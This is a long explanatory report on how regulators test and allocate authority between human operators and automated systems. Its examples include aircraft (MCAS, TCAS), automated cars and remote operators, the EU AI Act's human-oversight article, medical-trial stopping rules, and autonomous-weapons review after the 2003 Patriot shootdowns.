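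People also disagree about including pilots from foreign airlines, as the 2020 Act requires. Several of the FAA evaluators whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed worried that these pilots' results would be hard to interpret, because the agency does not control their training and cultural norms may discourage some of them from admitting difficulty. These are real problems for a small test, but both of the lost aircraft belonged to foreign airlines, and a company that sells worldwide needs to know how its customers' pilots will respond. Testing more crews would be better than leaving these pilots out.

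### Designing a realistic emergency

Testers can avoid Boeing's error by simulating the cause of a fault and letting all its effects follow. For MCAS, that would have meant feeding a false reading from one sensor into the simulator, which would have produced the stick shaker, the conflicting instruments and the nose-down pushes together. In its 2023 report, GAMA advises testing assumptions about pilots both in isolation and in combination with other cockpit systems, including those the company has not changed. Similarly, testers could make a self-driving car's software lose track of an object during a test-track drive, without telling the test driver, and let the display and the car behave as they would after a real failure.

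Surprise is harder to reproduce because pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong, and each further failure they meet makes the test less realistic. GAMA's 2025 guidance recommends training pilots on the aircraft without drawing attention to the alert under test. It also describes "naïve" pilots, who know nothing about the test plan and had no part in developing the system. If a test needs a particular situation to arise, one pilot can follow a script while the other remains unaware of it.

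Cardosi and colleagues regard simulator performance as a best case, so a reviewer should look for a margin like the one the NRC requires in its reactor trials.

No company can test every combination of faults, but it can use predictive error analysis, which GAMA (2024) covers in further guidance, to help choose which to test. Analysts set out their assumptions about the crew, break the task into steps, and identify the errors pilots could make. For an MCAS failure, the steps would include noticing the stabilizer's movement, recognising a runaway, choosing the right checklist, using the cutout switches and leaving them off. Pilots might take the stick shaker as a sign of a real stall, start with the airspeed checklist, or turn the power back on because the stabilizer is hard to move by hand. The company could then build its scenarios around these errors.

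Such an analysis is good at finding possible errors but does not show how common they are. The NTSB cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for evaluating how likely people are to make errors with a particular design. The board thought that better methods had probably appeared since, but was concerned that certification still did not require them.

### Signs of a weak test

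A reviewer should be cautious about a company's results if any of the following is true:

- The subjects are test pilots, or helped to develop the system. Their results may show what an expert can do, but are weak evidence about an ordinary crew.
- The subjects could guess which fault was coming, from the briefing, the training or earlier runs.
- The test reproduces a single symptom and leaves out the other alerts that the same fault would cause.
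- The company reports an average without the slowest result. In a French simulator study that Cardosi and colleagues describe, an automated system unexpectedly levelled off during a descent. Only seven of 16 pilots understood what was happening and responded correctly, in an average of 18 seconds. That average leaves out the nine who did not.
- The company has discarded a slow or failed crew without a written reason. One bad result may come from poor training or an unusual pair of pilots, but it may also be the most useful result in the test. Cardosi and colleagues found that FAA evaluators used to decide such cases by expert judgement and did not document their reasons.
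- Very few crews took part. As with the alarm drills at process plants, a short run of successes proves little.

Regulators are still making such judgements about the 737 MAX. In September 2026, the FAA suspended certification of the 737-10, the largest version, because of an error in a flight management software update. Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA estime que le défaut logiciel n'empêche pas la certification* (2026) reports that the software could switch to a simpler mode for controlling pitch during some go-arounds, when pilots abandon a landing and climb away. An FAA panel decided that the error increased pilots' workload but left them in control, so certification could resume. That conclusion is plausible, because a change of mode is much less dangerous than repeated nose-down pushes. But pilots are already busy during a go-around, and the best evidence for the panel's view would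 be a trial in which airline crews encountered the fault mid-go-around without warning.

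## Deciding whose judgement prevails when operator and machine disagree

Even good operators sometimes disagree with a machine. A controller may tell a pilot to descend while the aircraft's collision-avoidance system displays an instruction to climb, or a drowsy passenger may try to take the wheel of a car that is driving safely. There is rarely time to work out who is right, so regulators and standards bodies decide in advance whose judgement takes effect. Some rules favour the human, some favour the machine, and many rules for cars favour the human only if that person is ready to drive.

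### Stop buttons and the pilot's authority

Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, a person's decision to stop the machine always prevails. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine. A single action, such as hitting a red button, must be enough to trigger it. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets the button by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine.

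Giving workers the last word on stopping a machine suits a factory because a worker may see a trapped sleeve that no sensor can detect, while a needless stop usually interrupts production for a few minutes. EU machinery law does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop them any sooner. The standard also treats the button as an addition to guards and other protections, never a substitute, so a company can give workers the last word without counting on them to press it in time. The NRC's Part 53 does the same for reactor operators, who can always start a shutdown.

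US flight rules make the pilot in command the final authority on the operation of an aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break those rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send the FAA a written report if it asks for one. Regulators could not foresee every emergency, and a pilot may know things about the aircraft that nobody on the ground does. The FAA can use the report to review the decision afterwards, without delaying it at the time.

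Legal authority means little if operators cannot exercise it through the controls. The 737 MAX pilots never lost their authority over the aircraft, but MCAS kept moving the stabilizer after they had countered it. When a reviewer reads that the operator has final authority, they should therefore check which control the operator would use and whether the machine can undo the result seconds later.

### Collision warnings and air traffic control

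On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. A controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their TCAS instructed them to climb, but they continued to descend as the controller had told them. The Boeing's crew were also descending, following their own TCAS's instruction. The aircraft collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

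The controller's instruction for the Tupolev to descend could have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level. But the controller did not know that the two TCAS units had already exchanged signals and selected opposite directions. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, tightened its procedures in 2003. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if it contradicts the controller, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the conflict with the other aircraft is over.

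A controller may know more than TCAS about the wider traffic, and TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. The case for following TCAS anyway is that it coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres. A crew that decides for itself which instruction to trust may have good reasons and still cause a collision, because the other crew is relying on it to move the opposite way. TCAS therefore takes priority over the controller, but the pilot may disregard its instruction if following it would endanger the aircraft.

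Engineers also revised the software after Überlingen. A later version is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft moves the wrong way, which helps if a crew breaks the rule or has no time to follow it.

### Rockets that end their own flight

A rocket that strays from its path can endanger people on the ground. Traditionally, a range safety officer followed the tracking data and sent a radio command to destroy the rocket if necessary. Many rockets now carry a computer that compares their position and speed with limits loaded before launch, and triggers their destruction without an officer's command if they break those limits. SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew with such a system as its main protection in February 2017.

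Three months later, safety officials working under the old arrangement needlessly ended the flight of Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket. It had reached space when ground equipment lost its data, and their procedures required them to stop the flight. The company's investigation found that the rocket had been on course and that a contractor had misconfigured the equipment. An onboard computer would not have depended on the data link to the ground, and Rocket Lab switched to automatic termination in 2019.

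Under the automatic system, people exercise their judgement before launch, when they choose the limits and have time to test them, so a reviewer examines the limits instead of the officer's training. During flight, nobody can override the system to save a rocket for a reason the engineers did not foresee, but with no crew on board the loss is mostly financial.

Automation removes the officer's delay but does not ensure that the action works. When SpaceX's first full Starship rocket went out of control in April 2023, the automatic system fired its explosives, but the vehicle took about 40 seconds longer than expected to break up.

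### Drivers who have to be ready

Under UN Regulation No. 171, ordinary driver assistance systems support the driver without replacing them, so the driver remains responsible for control throughout. It is harder to decide whose judgement should prevail when an automated car lets the driver stop watching the road, because a driver who reaches for the wheel may have seen a danger the car missed or may have just woken up.

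Under UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021 for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, a driver who steers firmly enough overrides the system. However, the system may reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop.

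A broader rule, UN Regulation No. 185, covers automated driving in cars, buses and lorries. A UN forum adopted it in Geneva on June 24, 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to come into force about a month later, but the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on July 30 gives countries six months to respond. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. A country that objects or asks for more time is not bound on that date.

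*The UN GTR for ADS*, an account of the new rules by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, explains that the rules distinguish automated driving that needs a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from automated driving that does not. Before handing over control, the car must check that the fallback user is ready. If the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

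Readiness is hard to define. The regulation requires the user to look at the area relevant to driving, and countries were still adjusting that phrase in spring 2026. Under one proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rule-making, the area could include the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instruments, and a glance at a single zone might sometimes be enough. But the studies of takeovers found that a driver can look at the road for several seconds and still not understand the situation.

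In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed a set of changes, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. They include the following:

- A ready user would be in a physical position to operate the controls, look at several relevant areas, and have responded appropriately to the handover. Touching the steering wheel would no longer be a requirement.
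- The car would reduce its own control gradually as the user took over, and could increase it again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.
- If the user was still not ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover and bring itself to a safe state. If the user had started the handover, the car could instead carry on driving as before. It would tell the user why.
- Films and other activities that the car permits only during automated driving would stop as soon as the handover began.

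The same group wanted to settle whether a car must obey a user who asks to switch off the automation. It feared that readers might take the adopted text to require the car to begin a handover whenever a user requests one. In a vehicle that needs no fallback user, that user could be a drunk passenger. The group proposed that such a vehicle begin a handover only if it can establish that the user is available to drive. It also wanted the car to respond to every request, though not necessarily with a handover.

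These changes seem sensible, but they make the human's authority depend on a sensor. If the car wrongly classifies an alert driver as asleep, that driver cannot take over even after seeing a real danger. A reviewer should ask how often the readiness check wrongly passes or fails a driver, and test it with people in sunglasses or in unusual seating positions. It would also help if a driver who fails the check could still request a safe stop, since stopping does not require the person to drive.

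For fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally let an on-board operator deactivate the system or request a safe stop, but not drive. In a vehicle that people could also drive manually, control could pass between person and system only when the vehicle was stationary. This avoids giving a driver only two seconds to regain control, but it would be impractical for a car that drives itself only on the motorway. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March.

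Approval under the UN regulation will depend heavily on judgement. According to the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it relies more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests. Official guidance may be adopted in March 2027, about two months after the regulation could take effect, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

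### Police officers and emergency officials

A police officer in the road may disagree with the machine. Under draft guidance on the UN regulation, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, an automated vehicle must have ways to detect and respond to instructions from such officials, for example to pull over or avoid a road. The manufacturer may meet this requirement by handing control to a fallback user, using remote staff, or letting the official drive.

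The officer can see the accident or fire that explains the instruction and has legal authority over everyone else on the road. But an official may not be there. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objected to a provision in a parallel draft UN regulation that would keep a vehicle stationary after a collision unless a road safety official directed otherwise. The alliance pointed out that emergency services may take a long time to arrive in parts of the United States. A damaged car could be more dangerous in a live lane than on the hard shoulder.

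Under California's 2026 rules, as the California DMV describes them, local emergency officials can electronically close an area to self-driving vehicles, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The company must comply regardless of how its software assesses the streets. Companies must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Waymo often took far longer during the December 2025 power cut.

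### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a general rule to many different machines. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
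- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse what it has produced;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article gives the overseer the final decision but requires that the halt leave the system in a safe state. ISO 13850 does not express this requirement in the same way. A provider whose system has no safe way to stop therefore cannot simply add a button that cuts the power.

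Warning people about over-reliance is unlikely to be enough, since instructions did not prevent automation bias in earlier studies. A provider would have a stronger case if it could show that overseers reject a reasonable share of planted errors. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

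The act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although it allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. However, two people who see the same blurred image are likely to make similar errors.

High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Article 14 largely does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because the EU regulates them through their own approval laws. The Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

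None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for the products.

### What remote staff may do

A remote operator's power depends mainly on whether they can drive the vehicle. In documents from October 2026, GlobalAutoRegs reports a British proposal to sort remote support into four kinds. Remote termination disables automated driving until someone lifts the order. Fleet managers observe vehicles without driving them. Remote assistants give the system information while it continues to drive, and remote drivers do some or all of the driving.

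Waymo's staff are assistants. The Australian National Transport Commission's *Automated vehicle safety reforms* describes an assistant's typical tasks as plotting a route around an obstacle or confirming one that the system has suggested.

Tesla's remote staff in Austin and Palo Alto can go further, taking direct control of a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Futurism, drawing on a Wired report, quotes the company's letter about this to Senator Ed Markey, who had questioned seven robotaxi companies. Tesla says direct control lets staff promptly move a vehicle out of a compromising position. It refused to tell Markey how often this happens, saying the figure is a trade secret.

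| | What a remote operator may do | Who steers and brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path | The software |
| Tesla | As a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | The remote operator |
| EU rule, 2022 text | Deactivate the system, request a safe stop, confirm a manoeuvre while the vehicle is stationary, or ask a vehicle that has made a safe stop to move nearby at up to 6 km/h | The software |

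The speed limit matters because video and commands take time to travel. Suppose the link adds 0.3 seconds and the remote driver needs one second to react. At 10 mph (16 km/h), a car that brakes hard travels about 7 metres after an obstacle appears before it stops. At 50 km/h, it travels about 32 metres. A low limit removes much of the risk from delay, but it does not help if the camera fails to show the driver a child beside the wheel.

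An assistant's advice can be just as consequential as direct steering. Waymo has said that its software does not rely solely on an assistant's input and stays in control at all times, so the software formally makes the final decision. Yet in the Austin school bus case, the car acted on an assistant's wrong answer. A reviewer should examine how the software handles wrong answers as well as who formally controls the vehicle.

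The new UN regulation leaves much of this open. It refers to both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to explain that both terms mean support with tactical decisions while the system does all the driving. The EU rule gives lane choice and overtaking as examples of such decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the experts had failed to agree on definitions, and in May 2026 they listed remote assistance among the topics the first version had not addressed. Britain has since suggested considering what a vehicle should do when expected remote support does not arrive.

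California moved sooner, with April 2026 rules that set licensing qualifications for remote staff and permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants. The California DMV took its definitions of the two jobs from SAE International, an engineering standards body, after companies complained that its earlier wording did not match industry practice.

Regulating both jobs is reasonable. A driving licence shows that an assistant has learned the traffic rules, including the rule about stopped school buses, but not that the assistant can interpret an unfamiliar street from a few camera images or resist a prompt that invites a quick answer. A company should test those skills separately and include some scenes in which the right answer is to wait.

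### Working out who should prevail

Four considerations explain most of the differences between these arrangements: who has the better information, how much time there is, whether stopping is itself safe, and which error would do more harm.

| Disagreement | Better information | Time | Is stopping safe? | Who prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker and factory machine | Often the worker | Seconds | Usually | The worker |
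| Controller and TCAS | TCAS, about the two aircraft | Under a minute | An aircraft cannot stop | TCAS |
| Safety officer and rocket computer | Usually the computer | Seconds | Safer for people below, but it destroys the rocket | The computer |
| Driver and automated car | Depends on whether the driver is watching | Seconds | Depends on the road | The driver, if ready |

A simple calculation shows how the costs matter. Suppose an operator wants to stop a machine that would otherwise continue. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *M* the harm from missing a real danger, and *N* the harm from a needless stop. Stopping is the better choice if

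*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *N*, which is the same as *p* > *N* ÷ (*N* + *M*).

If missing a danger at a factory press is 10,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the worker's call to stop should prevail whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.01%. On a busy motorway, where a sudden stop may cause a crash, missing a danger might be only four times as bad as stopping needlessly, which raises the threshold to 20%.

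The relevant figure is how often the operator is right when the two disagree, which can be very different from how often the operator is right overall. In a hypothetical example, a machine and an operator face 10,000 scenes, ten of them dangerous. The machine recognises nine of the dangers and never stops needlessly. The operator has an 80% chance of recognising each danger, independently of the machine, and wants to stop in 1% of the safe scenes. The operator therefore has an 80% chance of catching the one danger the machine misses, and will want to stop needlessly about 100 times. This operator judges about 99% of all scenes correctly but is wrong in about 99% of the cases where only the operator wants to stop.

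Even so, the operator should prevail at the factory press, because a chance of almost 1% is far above the threshold of 0.01%. On the motorway, the same operator should not be able to order an abrupt stop. But a test driver in that position can usually take the wheel and keep driving, so a needless takeover is much less harmful than a needless stop. It therefore makes sense to let an alert test driver take over at will, even when the software is usually right.

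The calculation needs figures that a company may not have, especially for a new machine. Until reviewers have good evidence of how often the machine misses dangers, they should be slow to let it overrule an attentive person. TCAS has priority in a narrow task for which engineers could specify the right response in advance, but few self-driving decisions are that well defined.

Who has the last word can also depend on whether the decision is to stay or to move. When a car has stopped for what may be a school bus, waiting is usually safe and driving on may kill a child. The company could let either the software or the assistant keep the car there, and require both to agree before it moves. If each would wrongly clear one bus in 100, and their errors were independent, both would do so once in 10,000 times. The benefit would be smaller in practice because both depend on the same cameras. The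 rule would also cause more delay. If each independently objected to 5% of safe departures, the car would wait needlessly in almost 10% of them. For a car stopped on a railway crossing, the rule would have to be reversed so that either party could move it off the tracks.

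## How ethics committees and weapons reviewers treat human judgement

Research ethics committees and weapons reviewers have to decide how far to trust an operator before anyone has much experience of the machine. An ethics committee usually lets a clinician stop a machine at any moment, but does not rely on that clinician alone to keep the whole trial safe. The US military requires autonomous weapons to allow for human judgement, but it has not clearly defined how much is enough.

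### What an ethics committee decides

Suppose a hospital wants to test a robot that helps stroke patients practise walking, while a physiotherapist walks alongside with a stop button. If the US health department funds the study, the ethics committee applies 45 CFR 46, the federal rules on research with people. It must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to participants, and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the study may produce. Where appropriate, the researchers must also plan to monitor the data for signs of harm.

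The study must minimise risk, so if an overhead harness would prevent falls, the committee can ask why the researchers want to rely on the physiotherapist's reflexes instead. The researchers would need a good reason, for instance that a harness changes the way patients walk.

These approval criteria protect the people researchers study. A visitor whom the robot might knock over in the corridor is not normally a participant, because the researchers collect no information about visitors. The rules exclude most pedestrians near a self-driving test car for the same reason, and 45 CFR 46 does not usually cover a company that tests with its own money. The licensing regulator is mainly responsible for protecting those pedestrians.

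A second set of rules, 21 CFR 812, covers trials of medical devices, whoever pays for them. The committee must decide whether the device poses a "significant risk", meaning a potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The company proposes an answer, but the committee can disagree. A significant-risk study needs approval from both the committee and the Food and Drug Administration. Because the definition is based on the potential for harm, it makes sense for a committee to classify the robot as if nobody held the stop button, and consider the physiotherapist afterwards. Alexander and colleagues recommend the same order for autonomous systems in general.

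Participants may withdraw from a study at any time, and the committee can suspend or end the study's approval if researchers break the conditions of that approval or if participants suffer unexpected serious harm. Under the device rules, an investigator must report an unanticipated serious effect to the company and the committee within 10 working days. If the company concludes that the effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must stop the affected part of the study within five working days of reaching that conclusion and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect. In an emergency, an investigator may depart from the approved plan to protect a participant, but must report this within five working days. Pilots may similarly break flight rules in an emergency and explain their decision later.

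In the European Union, Regulation 2017/745 governs medical device trials, and a negative opinion from an ethics committee can block one. A company that halts a trial for safety reasons must tell the authorities within 24 hours. Companies must also report any device defect that could have caused serious harm if nobody had intervened. If a robot lurches and a physiotherapist prevents a serious fall, the company may therefore have to report the event even though nobody was hurt. The US definition of a reportable event mainly covers harm that has occurred, but its broad category for other serious problems might include a prevented fall.

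### Stopping a session and stopping a trial

The physiotherapist can end a session on a hunch, because a needless stop loses only a few minutes of practice. Ending the whole trial is a much bigger decision, because it may keep a good robot from thousands of later patients, while continuing with a dangerous one will injure more participants.

One physiotherapist sees too little to make that decision. Suppose 20 patients train at ten clinics and three of them fall, each at a different clinic. Three physiotherapists have each seen one fall, which they may put down to the patient being tired, and the other seven have seen nothing wrong. Some staff may also have helped develop the robot and want it to succeed.

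Researchers often fix stopping rules before the trial begins. A rule might require a halt after a certain number of falls, however confident the staff feel. Larger or riskier trials may also have a data monitoring committee, a group of independent clinicians and statisticians who examine the results from all the clinics as they come in. The committee can notice patterns that a count of falls would miss, such as all the falls happening on the same type of floor. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or end, but the company or institution running the trial normally decides.

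A stopping rule protects participants only if researchers obey it. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The US government later alleged that the researchers had continued the study after earlier participants suffered toxic reactions that should have ended it. The university settled the case without admitting wrongdoing.

### A stopping rule worked through

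Suppose the committee would accept a robot that causes 5% of patients to fall during the study, but not one that causes 20% to fall. The researchers propose to stop the study if at least three of its 20 patients fall.

If the true rate is 5%, the chance that nobody falls is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance of exactly one fall is 38%, and of exactly two, 19%. These add up to 92.5%, so the rule has a 7.5% chance of stopping a trial of an acceptable robot. If the true rate is 20%, the chance of stopping is 79%.

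Under this rule, a dangerous robot might injure many people before the trial ends. The researchers could add an earlier check that stops the trial if at least two of the first ten patients fall.

| Rule | Chance of stopping if 5% fall | Chance of stopping if 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more falls among 20 patients | 7.5% | 79% |
| The same, plus two or more among the first ten | 12% | 83% |

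With the extra check, a trial of the dangerous robot has a 62% chance of ending after ten patients, which would spare the other ten. But the check also makes a trial of the acceptable robot more likely to stop by chance.

Whether the rule stops a trial also depends on what the researchers count. If the robot makes 20% of patients lose their balance and the physiotherapists catch three-quarters of them, only 5% fall, and even the stricter rule has just a 12% chance of stopping the trial. Counting catches as well as falls would raise that chance to 83%. A committee that reads only the injury figures may therefore approve a robot for use at home, where no physiotherapist will be present to catch patients.

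A nervous physiotherapist may catch patients who were in no danger, so someone outside the clinic should review each catch and decide whether to count it, preferably without knowing how close the trial is to its limit.

### What published trials report

Automated insulin delivery is one of the most thoroughly tested autonomous medical technologies. A sensor measures a person's glucose, and software adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes. In a 2019 trial by Brown and colleagues, 168 people with type 1 diabetes spent six months using either such a system or a sensor and pump without full automation. People with the automated system spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, and one person with the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of too little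 insulin.

The participants were also the operators, since they could switch off the automation and manage the pump themselves. The researchers reported that the automation was active for a median of 90% of the time, but this does not show how often people overruled the software. The other 10% could include lost sensor signals as well as deliberate takeovers, and a brief intervention that prevented harm would hardly change the percentage.

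Surgical researchers have instead measured how often people adjust a robot's work. In 2016, Shademan and colleagues reported that a robot had stitched pigs' intestines under a surgeon's supervision. It needed no adjustment about 60% of the time, and people made small corrections the rest of the time. Those corrections kept the stitching accurate, so their number does not show how many dangers people averted. A reviewer cannot calculate from either study how many dangers the operators missed.

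*Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, describes tests in Trondheim, Norway, in which a small version of a driverless passenger ferry ran into the harbour after its positioning system failed. At the start of 2021, the project had no settled plan for who would operate the ferry or how they would intervene in an emergency, so an ethics committee reviewing this plan for a study with passengers would have had no operator to assess. The operator was supposed to be able to step in from a remote control centre, but none of the shipping projects that Hoem and colleagues reviewed had built one. No one collected data on failures systematically, and the Norwegian Maritime Authority did not require it.

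There appears to be no published evidence of how much weight ethics committees give to an operator's judgement. The rules set out what a committee must find, but not how much a clinician with a stop button reduces a study's risk. Researchers could investigate this by sending several committees versions of the same proposal, some with strong evidence about the operator and some with none.

### The Patriot crews of 2003

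The operator of a weapon under review may have to stop it from killing the wrong people. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system twice failed to do this. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both airmen. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, though nobody was hurt.

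The British inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Patriot crew requested an identification signal and received no reply, probably because the aircraft's equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was heading for them. If they had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the software would have reclassified it.

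The inquiry found causes beyond the crew's poor decision. The software's criteria for this type of missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them.

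The crew made the final decision but had almost no independent information to base it on, and checking the screen again would have shown them the same wrong label. A tank operator has a similar problem when the alarm depends on the same faulty gauge as the controls.

In the second shootdown, the machine had more control. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write US policy on autonomous weapons, the crew received an order to ready their launchers. The order was meant as preparation, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

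The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It criticised the identification equipment, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that taught crews to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the period when Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

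Because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles, even rare errors mattered. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 10,000, the software would have labelled about four friendly flights as missiles, alongside nine real missiles. A crew therefore needs some way to question a label that is usually right.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets US Department of Defense policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve every target. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Commanders may therefore exercise their judgement earlier, when they choose where, when and against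 what to use the weapon, much as rocket engineers set flight limits before launch.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military puts them into use. At the first review, they check that the design includes what people will need to exercise judgement. At the second, they check that the weapon's displays, procedures and training have been shown to work for this purpose. They must also confirm that:

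- trained operators can readily understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off;
- tests have covered realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to interfere;
- engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in an unintended way;
- someone will monitor changes in how and where the military uses it.

If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing.

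These requirements are sensible, and several address problems that the Patriot inquiries found. But the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to decide and no limit on how many wrong targets an operator may fail to notice, so two reviewers could disagree about whether the same trial results showed an appropriate level of judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

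A vague standard has a practical advantage because no single rule about human approval would suit both fast and slow decisions. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds, while a commander planning an attack on a building may have days. Other governments also use broad wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. Under either phrase, a reviewer would still have to decide what evidence is enough.

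### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts some weapons from senior review because an operator supervises them. The main exemption covers systems that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as the systems target equipment and not people. A Patriot battery that protects a base from missiles seems to qualify.

The exemption has a reasonable purpose, because incoming missiles leave no time for lengthy decisions and people will die if a weapon holds fire too often. The Department of Defense makes this point in its definition of failure, where it states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

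But the exemption relies on operators' judgement in situations where they have the least time to use it. Under the directive's definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur," which requires enough time to act. A reviewer could test this in a realistic simulator, as the NRC tests reactor crews, by feeding in false tracks and checking whether ordinary crews stop the weapon in time. The Patriot crew had longer to decide than a test driver usually gets, but still shot down the friendly Tornado.

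### What legal reviewers assume about operators

Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions separately requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its own rules require legal reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before formal development and another before the weapon enters use.

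Lawyers review a weapon together with the way the military expects to use it, so they may have to make assumptions about its operators. Suppose a weapon cannot reliably tell a military lorry from a civilian one. It might be lawful if operators use it only where there are no civilian vehicles, but unlawful on an ordinary road. An approval that depends on this restriction relies on the operators' judgement, so the lawyers need evidence that operators will know when civilian vehicles are present.

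Spayne, Lacey and colleagues explain in *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?* that in Britain, equipment authorities show that a machine is "safe to operate", while separate training authorities make sure that people "operate safely", much as cars have roadworthiness tests and drivers have licences. Spayne and colleagues argue that neither process suits a machine that makes its own decisions, because equipment authorities cannot assess it with their usual software standards, and training authorities know how to train people but not how to check a machine's training data. They propose a third process to establish that a system can operate itself safely. People who might intervene in an emergency would still need ordinary training.

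The proposal addresses a gap, but a third process could create another if nobody tests the operator and the machine together. The Patriot crew had completed their training and the equipment was in service, but the fatal error arose because the software's criteria were broad and the crew had learned to trust them.

In the same project, the British Ministry of Defence's research ethics committee reviewed the plan to interview 20 defence and industry staff because the interviewees were research participants. People whom a finished weapon might endanger are not research participants, so their protection depends on the weapons reviewers.

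### A directive under revision

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The White House wants faster adoption of military AI, but also systems that people can monitor and correct. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and urged the Pentagon to tighten its definitions. The deadline passed in September, so reviewers may need to check whether a later text has replaced the directive's 2023 wording.

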